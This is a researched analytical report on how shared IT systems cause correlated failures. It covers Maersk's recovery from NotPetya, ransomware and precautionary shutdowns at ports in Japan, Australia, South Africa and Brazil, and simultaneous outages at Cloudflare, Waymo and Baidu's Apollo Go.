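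Some of the cargo Maersk delivered after the attack was already at sea when it happened, and much of the rest moved because others made allowances, so the recovery doesn't show that a shipping company can do 80% of its work with pen and paper. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the documents later. According to Banks, this was why 95% of containers arrived on time, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the queues in New Jersey and is best treated as an upper limit.

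Customers who could not wait switched to other shippers or paid for air freight. This was expensive, but it was possible because other carriers did not depend on Maersk's network. In the terms of the ten-terminal example, most of the lost 20% was probably diverted rather than stranded. If the world's main shipping lines had all used the same identity service, the same attack would have left customers far fewer alternatives.

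SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack* reports that Snabe put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. In 2019 Banks said $350 million, which according to Idaho National Laboratory included $30 million for the recovery. By 2025 his figure for the attack and the recovery had risen to $700 million, not counting lost revenue. That is very hard to reconcile with the earlier $30 million, and the article that gives the 2025 figure may contain errors, since it also says that 65% of Maersk's systems are on its own premises and 45% are in the cloud, which adds up to 110%. The chairman's range, given seven months after the attack, is the safest to use. All of these figures cover only Maersk's losses, not those of hauliers whose trucks sat outside the gates or factories that waited for parts.

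### The copy that survived

Banks shut down the whole company network, which he says took six to eight hours. At the Copenhagen headquarters, staff ran down corridors unplugging machines and jumped over turnstiles that no longer opened. Eight of the building's 3,492 computers still worked. The phones ran over the same network, so Banks had an assistant write the important numbers on paper.

Maersk set up a recovery centre in Maidenhead, west of London, and brought in the consulting firm Deloitte. Teams there could design a clean version of Windows, but they could not rebuild the network without Active Directory. Administrators called Maersk offices around the world to ask if anyone had an intact domain controller, and after many failed attempts they found one.

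In Greenberg's account, Maersk's only surviving domain controller was in Ghana. A power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya arrived, so the malware never reached it. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and none of the local staff had a visa for Britain. An employee therefore flew to Nigeria with the data and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London.

Maersk executives Powell and Banks tell it differently, both placing the surviving controller in Lagos, Nigeria. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Powell says it was flown to Copenhagen, and The Daily Swig adds that it had a first-class seat. Banks remembers a hard drive and the company jet. He was in charge at the time, which counts in favour of Lagos, but he gave his fullest account eight years later, and Powell had not yet joined Maersk when it happened. Nigeria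 appears in every version as either the source or the handover point, which may be why the accounts differ. The discrepancy hardly matters for learning from the case, because everyone agrees that a power cut in West Africa saved the only copy.

Maersk had not planned the backup that survived. A planned offline backup has a known location, a schedule and occasional restore tests, but Maersk had to find this one by telephone. The copy survived only because its site had lost power, and it would probably have been lost like the others if the power had come back while the malware was still active. "We were lucky," Powell said, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

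How lucky Maersk was is open to argument. If each of 150 sites were offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was offline at any given moment would be 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. If each were offline only 0.1% of the time, the chance would be 14%. These rates are invented, but they show that if a company relies on accidental outages to preserve a copy, running its data centres better makes it less likely to have one left.

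The executives also disagree about what would have happened without the copy. Powell called it the only reason that Maersk could recover, and said that the company had faced an "extinction-level event". Banks estimated that it saved up to four weeks. His account is more plausible, since a company can re-create its register of users and machines by hand, however slowly. Four more weeks of working from paper notes and relying on the patience of customs officers would still have seriously threatened the business.

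### Ten days or five weeks

In a famous description of the recovery, Snabe said Maersk had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months (quoted at length in Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Deloitte describes five weeks of work and more than 60,000 laptop builds.

The phase-by-phase account that Banks gave in 2019, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, largely rules out the claim that Maersk rebuilt 45,000 laptops in ten days. Maersk had built 2,000 by the ninth day and cannot have finished another 43,000 on the tenth. After nine days it did have a working Active Directory, so the rest of the recovery could follow.

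| Time since the attack | What Maersk had back |
|---|---|
| 3 days | An undamaged copy of Active Directory |
| 9 days | A working Active Directory, 2,000 laptops, and its most automated terminal |
| 13 or 14 days | Global applications |
| 4 weeks | All laptops, and online price quotes for customers |
| 5 weeks | Core IT as a whole, including an upgrade to Windows 10 |
| 3 months | The full business |

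Deloitte is the source for the terminal and the five weeks, and Banks's 2025 talk is the source for the three months. The core of the network was therefore back after roughly ten days, and the core IT was rebuilt after five weeks. Even the entry for global applications is optimistic. In a notice to customers on 25 July, Maersk wrote in one paragraph that all of them were running and in another that the majority were, and it warned of manual processing and delays in some locations.

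The numbers of machines are harder to reconcile. Banks counted 49,000 destroyed laptops and about 3,500 destroyed servers out of 6,200, close to Snabe's totals. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives more than 60,000 infected PCs. That figure may include servers, since Banks's 55,000 infected PCs and 7,000 infected servers add up to 62,000, though he also said the company had only 6,200 servers. Deloitte's 60,000 laptop builds included a worldwide upgrade, which would have covered machines that NotPetya had not destroyed. Snabe's figure of 2,500 applications is about twice Banks's 1,200, with no obvious explanation. These discrepancies make little difference to the overall account, but the five weeks is a better basis for planning a recovery than the ten days.

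The speed of the recovery also depended on outside help. Maersk planned to distribute its new version of Windows on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. It instead sent the software over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks. Other companies lent engineers. A supplier whose own systems had failed in the same attack could not have offered its network or its engineers.

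### Whether Maersk could have decrypted its disks

NotPetya encrypted the machines it infected and demanded $300 for each. Banks said in 2025 that Microsoft managed to break the encryption, but only one device at a time, so Maersk decided to rebuild. That claim seems to conflict with Securelist's 2017 *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware*, which showed that the identification code on the ransom screen was random data. Even the attackers could not have worked out a key from it, so victims who paid would have got nothing.

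Both statements can be true, because the attackers had also made mistakes in their encryption. *Decrypting NotPetya/Petya*, by the security company CrowdStrike, traces the weakness to a faulty adaptation of a sound cipher, which made the program reuse the same secret material. An analyst who knows the original contents of part of a disk, such as a standard Windows file, can recover some of that material and use it to unlock other files. CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* reports that the company recovered 99.5% of the encrypted files on a test disk and almost all of those on most of the victims' disks it tried, though the victims' disks often required manual work. Positive Technologies, another security company, reported that its method might take several hours per drive.

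Banks's claim therefore holds up, including the part about one device at a time. At three hours each, 49,000 laptops would need 147,000 hours of processing, and Maersk would still have had to check every machine for leftover malware. Rhysider says Microsoft used 22,000 hours of computing for one PC. At that rate, the laptops would need about a billion hours. The published methods are so much faster that Microsoft must have used a different one, if Rhysider's figure is right at all.

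Maersk needed to recover only one domain controller, so a single successful decryption might have replaced the trip to West Africa. It is hard to say whether decryption would have worked on a damaged server, and soon enough to matter. A company could not sensibly count on it, because the next attacker may not make the same mistakes.

### What Maersk changed

Before the attack, Maersk's emergency plans dealt with individual assets, such as a ship or a terminal, and so treated failures as independent. The company had no plan for losing all its IT at once, and Powell said it had not regarded its computer networks as critical in the way that ports and ships were. The first question in the new crisis plan is whether an incident affects one asset or the whole company. Maersk also separated its plan for restoring IT from its plan for working without any, because people who write the two together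 tend to assume that some of the technology will still work.

The technical changes address the company's specific failures. Maersk removed permanent administrator rights in many parts of the business and keeps backups offline. Software now disconnects a suspicious device from the network before anyone checks with its owner, which makes sense after an attack that took seven minutes. Powell's target for restoring Active Directory became 24 hours instead of nine days, though in the reports of his talks this is an aspiration and not a test result.

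Banks cited one incident as evidence that the new defences work. Bad Rabbit, a relative of NotPetya, infected the computer of a Maersk employee in Russia through a news website and spread no further. He dated this to November 2018, although the well-known Bad Rabbit outbreak was in October 2017. He conceded that the circumstances were not identical to NotPetya's. In particular, nothing suggests that this employee's computer held a domain administrator's credentials.

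On 11 November 2026, Maersk disclosed in *IT security incident* (2026) that someone had broken into a local legacy system from an earlier acquisition and taken data. Maersk said it had found no sign of any effect on its other systems or its customers' systems, and that bookings continued as usual. Three days earlier, a ransomware gang called WhiteArmor had claimed an attack on LF Logistics, a Hong Kong company that Maersk bought in 2022. The gang said it had stolen 100 gigabytes of data and demanded $5 million, according to *Shipping giant Maersk says recent cyber incident affected legacy system* (Greig, 2026). Maersk did not name the breached system or confirm a link to WhiteArmor's claim.

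In 2017 an attack that began in one local system brought down the whole company, whereas Maersk says it lost only one local system in 2026. But one contained incident does not prove that the new design works. Maersk made its statement while its investigation was still under way. The intruders took data and may never have tried to spread, whereas NotPetya spread to every machine it could reach. The old system may also have been separate only because Maersk had not yet connected it. In that case, the company was protected by chance, as it was by a power cut in 2017.

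## Port attacks compared: what stopped and what kept working

Terminals on the same coast, or even in the same harbour, may or may not share a control system. When an attack stops some of them and spares others, the difference is evidence of how much harm sharing a system does. Maersk's terminals were too scattered for that comparison, but several ports attacked since 2021 allow it.

### Nagoya: five terminals, one system

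All five container terminals at Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, depend on the Nagoya United Terminal System, run by an association of port companies. Early on 4 July 2023, attackers encrypted the system's servers with ransomware, malicious software that locks files so that attackers can demand money for the key. All five terminals stopped handling containers and did not restart until the afternoon of 6 July, about two and a half days later.

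After an inquiry, Japan's transport ministry judged that the attackers most likely got in through a remote-access connection used for maintenance. The operators had backups, but they reportedly found malware in those too and had to remove it before restarting. Five terminals waited while the operators made sure the backups were clean.

Different companies operate the terminals at Nagoya, but this gave the port no protection because they had chosen to share the software. An outsider who looked only at ownership would have thought the port was diversified.

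### DP World Australia: a company unplugs its own ports

DP World handles about 40% of Australia's container trade through terminals in Brisbane, Sydney, Melbourne and Fremantle. Late on Friday 10 November 2023, it detected a breach in the systems that coordinate its shipping. It disconnected its port networks from the internet to stop the intruders getting further, according to The Conversation's *Major cyberattack on Australian ports suggests sabotage by a foreign state actor*. Crews could still unload ships, but trucks could not get in or out to collect containers.

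Work resumed at 9:00 on Monday 13 November. ASIS International's *Cyberattack Disrupts Operations at Four Australian Ports* (2023) reports a three-day suspension, but the stoppage began late Friday and lasted closer to two and a half days.

DP World said later that month that the intruders had copied employee data but had not used ransomware. If so, the terminals stopped because the company disconnected them, and the attackers never disabled the software. DP World's account also makes ordinary theft look more likely than sabotage by a foreign state, which The Conversation had suggested within days of the breach.

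The disconnection may still have been the right decision. Nobody could know on the Friday night whether the intruders were about to encrypt everything, and a weekend's stoppage is much less disruptive than the five weeks Maersk needed to rebuild its core IT.

### Transnet in 2021: the gate fails first

The attack on Transnet on 22 July 2021 also disrupted truck access. Container terminals stopped because the attack had affected the system that manages trucks entering and leaving, according to BusinessLIVE's *SA container shipping hit by cyber attack days after failed insurrection* (2021). Transnet kept its railway and fuel pipelines running under alternative plans. Four days later, an industry source told Goddard (2021), in *Transnet cyberattack update*, that Navis was working inside the port of Durban but not yet at the gate.

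A terminal's gate is harder to run without computers than its cranes. A crane crew can work from a printed plan of the ship for a while, but much of the information gate staff need before releasing a truck, such as the customs decision, comes from outside the terminal.

However, unloading cannot continue for long if the gate is shut. If a terminal unloads 50 import containers an hour and none leave, it needs 1,200 more yard spaces every day, and the cranes must also stop once the yard is full. A terminal that can still unload ships may therefore be only a day or two from a complete stoppage.

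Transnet recorded ship movements manually and fell back on manual work in other operations too. TechCentral reported that bad weather had halted the terminals in the Eastern Cape and that the company planned to run them manually once it was safe. Cargo clearance moved to paper, and imports through Durban took significantly longer to process, according to UNCTAD's *Cyberattack, 2021*.

By 28 July, the South African Government had announced that Navis was fully restored and that customers could use their online links to it again. The outage had lasted about six days. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the attack, because rioting and looting had caused backlogs earlier in the month. Engineering News also notes that the attack came at the peak of the citrus export season.

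### Transnet in December 2026

Transnet found malicious software in Navis, a terminal operating system, on 4 December 2026. It quarantined the affected servers and took Navis offline as a precaution. The company also uses other terminal operating systems, and the shutdown affected five of its 15 terminals, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Africa’s Transnet Reports Quick Recovery After Cyberattack* (2026).

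Transnet tried to restart on Friday night. About an hour later its staff detected more malicious activity, The Maritime Executive reports, citing Reuters. On Saturday the company said it had contained the attack. On Sunday, with Navis still down, it declared *force majeure*, invoking a contract clause that excuses it from obligations it can't meet because of events beyond its control. allAfrica's *Cyber Attack Disrupts Five Transnet Container Terminals* (2026) reports that the company cited the impact of the threat and the length of the outage.

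During the stoppage, Transnet gave priority to refrigerated containers and reportedly turned away trucks carrying general cargo. The stoppage came while retailers were waiting for Christmas stock and about ten days after news of a medicine shortage caused by the backlog at Durban, as the cybersecurity researcher Noëlle Van der Waag-Cowling pointed out in an interview quoted by Malinga.

The second restart began more cautiously on Sunday night. SAnews' *Creecy welcomes recovery efforts of TPT Navis terminal operating system* (2026) describes how Transnet first restored the internal functions of Navis, then brought terminals back two at a time. Staff checked the system's stability and data integrity at each stage before continuing, according to allAfrica's *Transnet Port Terminals Recovers Navis System, Begins Phased Restoration of Terminals* (2026). Pier 1 in Durban came first and was due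 to resume full operations at 10:00 on Monday, less than three days after the shutdown.

Gibson reports that on Tuesday 8 December the terminals were back at about 70% of capacity, but Transnet was still reconnecting customers and other companies' systems, and force majeure remained in place. These connections came back last, as they had in 2021.

Transnet credited its investments since 2021 with helping it to manage the 2026 attack quickly. Comparing the two recoveries after four days modestly supports this. In 2021, Navis was by then working inside the port of Durban but not at the gate, while in 2026 container operations across the country were at 70%. But the 2021 attack disrupted much more of the company's IT, so part of the improvement may be because the 2026 attack was smaller or Transnet caught it earlier.

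The failed restart on Friday night suggests that Transnet had good reason to take Navis offline. It also shows a danger in reconnecting every terminal to a shared system at once, because if some malware remains, all of them are exposed to it again. Bringing terminals back two at a time limits that exposure, but the last ones in the queue wait longer.

Reports disagree about where the five terminals are. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News places them all in Durban, which is almost certainly a mistake. Transnet's statement refers to five container terminals "nationally". *SA’s container operations at 70% capacity after cyber-attack* (Malobola, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists Pier 1 in Durban, the container terminals in Cape Town, Ngqura and Port Elizabeth, and the multipurpose terminals in Durban and Cape Town. That makes six sites, and Transnet has not explained the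 difference. By every account except the Associated Press's, one precaution stopped container terminals in several cities, hundreds of kilometres apart.

### The terminal next door

Durban Gateway Terminal, in the same harbour as Pier 1, kept working on its own systems. A Philippine company now operates the terminal, which used to be Transnet's Pier 2. Van der Waag-Cowling described it as the only exception to a halt in container operations.

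Transnet still ran Pier 2 in 2021, when an attack disrupted the company's container terminals in Durban. By the time of the 2026 attack, Pier 2 was no longer on Transnet's systems, and it kept operating. Few comparisons between ports come closer to a controlled experiment, although the two attacks were different.

Munks (2026) observed in *Inside the Transnet hack* that the incident had inadvertently boosted the credibility of the terminal's operator, which had been under scrutiny. The terminal's computers escaped the attack, but it was in no condition to help its neighbours because it was still working through a backlog of ships. A freight forwarders' association put that backlog at about 17.2 days, according to an Associated Press story on Broadband Breakfast.

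Officials played down fears of congestion, saying Pier 1 was working two ships and only two were waiting at anchor. That is hard to reconcile with a backlog of more than two weeks next door, unless they counted only ships bound for Pier 1.

A terminal that keeps working can take its neighbours' cargo only if it has room. The terminals in the ten-terminal example had spare capacity, but Durban Gateway had a backlog. Its independence protected its own customers, but the terminal could do little for a shipper whose container was stuck at Pier 1. An operator who counts on a neighbour as backup needs to know how busy the neighbour is, as well as what software it runs.

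### Santos: the authority fails, the terminals carry on

Santos is the largest port in Brazil and handled 29.6% of the country's exports by volume in 2025. In November 2026 the port authority lost most of its computer systems for weeks, but ships and cargo kept moving. The terminals have separate systems from the authority's.

The trouble began when the lights flickered at the authority's headquarters at 8:03 on Friday 6 November, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Porto de Santos restabeleceu apenas 40% dos sistemas após ataque hacker* (2026). The backup power system at one of the authority's data centres cut off the supply completely instead of restoring it. Power was back by Saturday evening, and the problem seemed over. Early on Sunday, the computers lost access to their data storage, which disconnected the central system, and technicians could not bring it back.

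Staff at the Santos port authority switched to scheduling traffic, registering arrivals and preparing bills by hand. Companies at the port told Folha de S.Paulo that tighter security procedures had slowed loading and unloading (*Porto de Santos diz que recuperou 70% de cópias de arquivos*, 2026). The terminals kept operating because their systems are independent of the authority's. The two sides exchange data automatically, but the container terminals' association said both remain autonomous.

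A third system, Porto Sem Papel ("paperless port"), also helped. Public agencies and port companies exchange much of the port's paperwork through this federal platform, which the attack did not affect, according to Jeronymo (2026), in *Porto de Santos*. If the authority had hosted the platform on its own servers, the companies might have had to do far more on paper.

Recovery was slow. By 12 November the authority had recovered about 70% of its backup files and expected its website and other internal systems to return that day. More than two weeks later it estimated that only 40% of its systems were working. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a recovered file is of little use until the program that reads it runs again. The authority was also adding a layer of security to each system before reconnecting it. On 7 December, a month after the first power fault, some systems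 were still unavailable, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Porto de Santos recupera acesso a áreas de segurança após ataque* (2026).

A month is much longer than any of the container outages at Nagoya, in Australia or in South Africa, yet the damage to trade appears to have been smaller. The length of an outage is therefore a poor measure of the damage it does. An operator that can keep working on paper, as the authority did, has time to rebuild carefully. With five terminals stopped, Transnet tried to restart within hours and failed.

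### Who attacked Santos, and whether they wanted money

The Santos port authority and the companies at the port disagree about whether there was a ransom demand. Intrieri and Teixeira (2026), in *Porto de Santos tem sistemas fora do ar; autoridade portuária investiga causas*, report that a criminal group calling itself N0n claimed on 12 October to have broken into the port's system. The group demanded payment in cryptocurrency in a dark web post, with a deadline that expired at the beginning of November, just before the systems failed.

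Businesses at the port believe that the attackers asked for money or tried to negotiate. The authority denies this and argues that a demand would make no sense, because criminals know that public bodies do not pay. That argument is weak, since criminals sometimes attack public bodies, and the timing of N0n's deadline supports the businesses' account. But groups like N0n have reason to exaggerate, and a post on the dark web does not prove that anyone contacted the authority. Both sides may sincerely believe their own accounts.

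The role of the power fault is also unclear. Jeronymo reported on 10 November that the authority had confirmed a cyberattack that brought down its systems, electricity and internet access. By the end of the month, the authority said it could not tell how the power failure and the attack were related. Dormant malware may have become active when the machines restarted, or an ordinary electrical fault may have done some of the damage that people later blamed on hackers.

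Folha de S.Paulo reports that government officials thought a commercial motive unlikely and favoured the theory that hackers had used AI to automate the attack. By 1 December, the federal police had named neither a culprit nor a motive, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Santos port hack shows where Brazil's cyber defenses run out* (2026). These disputes make it hard to know how far the attackers tried to get, but they don't affect the observation that the terminals kept working.

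### Disconnecting a shared system is itself an outage

DP World and Transnet both stopped their own terminals to contain an intrusion. Each company's terminals shared a network or a program, so a suspected intrusion in one part of it stopped them all.

Operators have good reason to disconnect on weak evidence. Suppose that disconnecting loses three days of work and ignoring a real attack loses five weeks. If losses are proportional to the time lost, and disconnecting reliably prevents the longer outage, then disconnecting is the better choice whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 3/35, or about 9%. It is therefore sensible to disconnect at a 10% suspicion, even though nine in ten such alarms will be false. The threshold is lower still if a false alarm takes only a day to rule out.

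Calculations about sharing a system must therefore include precautionary shutdowns in its yearly failure probability q, along with successful attacks and breakdowns. A well-defended system could have a higher q than we would expect from its security record if its operators are quick to shut it down. Better detection may cause more shutdowns, though each should be shorter.

The number of alarms is probably rising too. The maritime security company CYTUR detected 78% more cyber threats and ransomware aimed at the industry in 2026, according to The Maritime Executive. Another security company, Trellix, found 67% more ransomware between April and September than in the same months of 2025. Both figures come from security companies, and neither measures how many ports stopped. But an operator who estimates q from the quiet years before 2021 will probably underestimate it.

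Terminals controlled by AI can also fail together, and in one respect these failures are harder to contain than malware. With malware, an operator can sometimes identify the infected machines and leave the rest running. If ten terminals run copies of one AI model and one copy starts giving dangerous instructions, the other nine have the same learned behaviour. Unless the cause is clearly local, such as a broken camera, the operator has to consider stopping all ten.

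### Did separate systems really limit the damage?

Durban Gateway and the Santos terminals kept working. Both had their own systems, but this does not establish that having separate systems was the reason.

The other terminals stopped because Transnet took Navis offline, whether or not the malware had reached their own machines. Durban Gateway would have stopped too if it had still depended on Transnet's Navis. Having separate systems therefore almost certainly helps a terminal keep working through a precautionary shutdown like this one. But the attackers may have had no interest in Durban Gateway, and nothing in the public record suggests that they tried to get in, so its survival is much weaker evidence that its defences would have held against malware that spreads by itself.

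The objection is stronger for Santos. The attack hit an authority that registers ships, controls access and sends bills, which staff can do by hand for a time. It did not hit the software that directs cranes to containers. Transnet's ports authority also kept ships moving with handwritten records in 2021, even though it belonged to the same company as the terminals that stopped. So Santos may have kept going mainly because the attackers reached work that could be done on paper. If they had reached a container terminal's operating system instead, that terminal would probably have stopped while the others continued on their own systems. Separation would still have limited the damage, but this attack did not test whether it works.

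Separate ownership protects terminals less than separate systems do. Nagoya's terminals had different operators and stopped together, whereas ten of Transnet's own terminals stayed outside the Navis shutdown. The comparison is imperfect, since terminals for coal or cars may depend less on such software anyway. Still, for a port planner, knowing which systems a terminal needs to move cargo is more useful than knowing who owns it.

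The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because an attack that stops one small terminal for a day rarely makes international news, while one that stops five does. They therefore overstate how often port attacks stop several terminals at once. They are more reliable as evidence of how terminals stop together once a shared system is down.

Even when separate systems protect a terminal, the protection is only partial, because terminals still share roads, customs officers, shipping schedules and a port authority. The private terminals became congested in 2021, and the independent terminals at Santos slowed down because the authority had to tighten its checks.

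| Case | What the sites shared | What stopped | For how long | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transnet, July 2021 | Company IT, including Navis | Container terminals at four ports | About 6 days until Navis was fully back | Other port functions, partly by hand |
| Nagoya, July 2023 | One terminal system, used by several companies | All five container terminals | About 2.5 days | No container terminal |
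| DP World Australia, November 2023 | Company network, which DP World disconnected | Truck access at terminals in four cities | About 2.5 days | Unloading of ships |
| Transnet, December 2026 | Navis, which Transnet took offline | Five terminals in several cities | Under 3 days for the first; 70% of capacity after 4 | Durban Gateway and ten other Transnet terminals |
| Santos, November 2026 | The port authority's systems | Electronic scheduling, arrival records and billing | Over a month for some systems | Terminals, more slowly, and the federal document platform |

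## Outages in which AI-run fleets and networks failed together

The port attacks hit conventional software. Between November 2025 and March 2026, three services that depend on machine learning also failed in many places at once: Cloudflare's web network, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco and Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan. Nobody has shown that an attacker caused any of these failures.

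An AI-run service can fail because its model makes a bad decision, the model receives bad data, machines lose contact with the operator's computers, or the staff who help the machines cannot keep up. Identifying the cause of each outage matters because the remedies differ, and a better model, for example, won't restore a lost connection.

### Cloudflare: one file for every machine

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of computers that stand between websites and their visitors. When someone opens a customer's page, the request first reaches a Cloudflare machine. A program called the *proxy* checks the request and either answers it from a stored copy or passes it to the website. In one check, a machine-learning model scores every request for how likely it is to have come from a bot (an automated program). Customers can set rules that block likely bots.

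A file lists the *features*, or traits of a request, that the model uses to compute the score. Bot operators change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare builds a new version of the file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines.

On 18 November 2025, a faulty feature file caused most of Cloudflare's core traffic to fail on and off for about three hours. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), traces the fault to a change engineers made to database permissions as part of work on security and reliability. The query that builds the file did not specify which database to read, which had caused no trouble while it could access only one. After the change, it could also access a second set of tables, and it listed features more than once.

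The proxy had space for 200 features and normally used about 60. Prince says the bad file had more than 200, so the list must have more than tripled. He also describes the file as doubling in size, but that would have meant only about 120 features, which would have fitted.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of the proxy to a newer one. The newer version crashed when the bad file exceeded the limit, so visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules against bots therefore blocked large numbers of real visitors, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

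| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Visitors see the first errors (Prince gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and engineers start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch two dependent services to the older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the cause and concentrate on restoring an earlier version |
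| 14:24 | They stop producing and distributing new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services are back to normal |

Finding the cause took more than two of the three hours, partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, and only the updated parts of the database produced a bad file, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after the company's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, also went down. The status page's failure turned out to be a coincidence.

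Changing the database gradually was a sensible precaution, but it did nothing to limit the damage because the file built from the database went to every machine, however few parts of the database had changed. Gradual changes to one system don't contain an error if the next system sends the result to every machine.

The failure then spread to other Cloudflare services that relied on the proxy. One of them, Access, checks the identity of people who log in to their employers' applications. Most Access users could not log in until engineers began to bypass the proxy at 13:05, although anyone already logged in could continue. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because its login page used a Cloudflare bot test that was down. After the correct file arrived, a backlog of login attempts slowed the panel again until about 15:30.

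### How customers got around Cloudflare

Before Cloudflare fixed the fault, some customers changed their DNS records to send visitors directly to their own servers, according to *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring service. The first did so at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. Many customers apparently wanted to know that the fault was not their own before they acted.

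The social network X switched away from Cloudflare at around 13:40 and remained reachable, though more slowly for users far from its servers. Network delay rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds in Tokyo and from 2.4 to 114 in Dublin, a small drawback compared with going offline. X also went without Cloudflare's protection during this time. A smaller company might not have had servers that could handle the full load, and a customer who needed Cloudflare's control panel to make the switch may have been unable to log in.

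Improvised workarounds create problems that outlast the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone planned to undo the changes. ThousandEyes found that some organisations returned to Cloudflare within hours of the repair, while others took a day or longer.

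The same supplier's file also disrupted OpenAI and Anthropic on the same morning, although they are competitors that train their own models. A business that paid for both so that one could back up the other might have found neither available. Asking a vendor which model it uses would not have revealed this risk.

The fault in this outage lay in the model's data and the channel that delivered it, not in what the trained model had learned. Any file that every machine has to read could have done similar damage. On 5 December, 17 days later, Cloudflare had a second outage, lasting about 25 minutes, after it changed its configuration to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw. Machine learning does add one danger, because a bot detector needs fresh data every few minutes to be useful, which gives its operator a strong reason to build a way to update every machine quickly and to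 keep the checks on those updates short.

### Waymo: too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo had a fleet of 800 to 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Many stopped at or in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars had crowded a single intersection.

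The cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But a car may also send staff a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

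The figure of 7,000 dark signals works out to between seven and nine per car for 800 to 1,000 cars. It is good evidence that the driving software could usually cope with a dark signal. It provides little evidence of how badly the support system fell short, because Waymo does not give the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of cars that got stuck.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. It is reasonable for a single car to ask for confirmation at an unfamiliar junction, and in a small outage only a few cars need an answer at the same time. In San Francisco, hundreds of cars with the same software met the same condition during the same hours and needed answers from the same staff. Because the requests were no longer independent, Waymo could have had enough staff for any normal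 day and still have been far short.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. Waymo's explanation, published shortly afterwards, describes a backlog that supports this reading.

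However, the software and the staffing are hard to separate, because the software determines how often a car requests help. One of Waymo's main remedies was an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. Fewer requests would have solved the problem just as well as more staff. The risk is that a car that requests help less often will sometimes go when a person would have told it to wait.

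In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offers other explanations as speculation: the power cut may have disrupted the mobile networks, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Waymo's account supports the explanation that the queue was overloaded, but it does not rule out these other problems as contributing causes.

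Smith also noticed that some cars were blocking each other. To clear a jam like this, staff have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case. A car stuck behind another may also need help, so the jam could lead to more requests for help. In the terms used for the ports, a common cause stopped the first cars, and a cascade may have stopped some of the rest.

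### When to stop a fleet

Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having problems. The company paused service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in groups.

Pausing a fleet early has the same logic as a port operator's decision to disconnect on suspicion, but a fleet is harder to stop safely. Unlike a crane, which can stop where it is, a taxi first has to find somewhere to park, perhaps with a passenger on board. Each minute of congestion makes that harder, so the best time to stop a fleet is before anyone can be sure it is necessary.

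A *minimal risk condition* is the state, often a stop, that an automated system enters when it cannot continue safely. Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard. A car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as able to manage without a driver.

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, said that public safety officers were having to move the stopped taxis themselves and were becoming a "default roadside assistance". During a disaster, the city would need those officers for other work. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when stopped taxis could block roads that ambulances and fire engines need.

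### Apollo Go: what the police and Baidu confirmed

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

Police said that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, but that passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. Their preliminary finding was a system failure, which could mean a fault in the driving model, the software around it, Baidu's servers or the link between the servers and the cars.

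Reuters (2026) attributes the usual figure, "at least 100" cars, to a traffic police officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper. The figure does not come from the official statement. A review published a hundred days after the outage, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. An automatically generated summary on Caixin Global's page puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars. If that is right, roughly one car in ten blocked a road. The rest may have been parked, off duty or unaffected, so it is unclear whether the fault reached the whole fleet.

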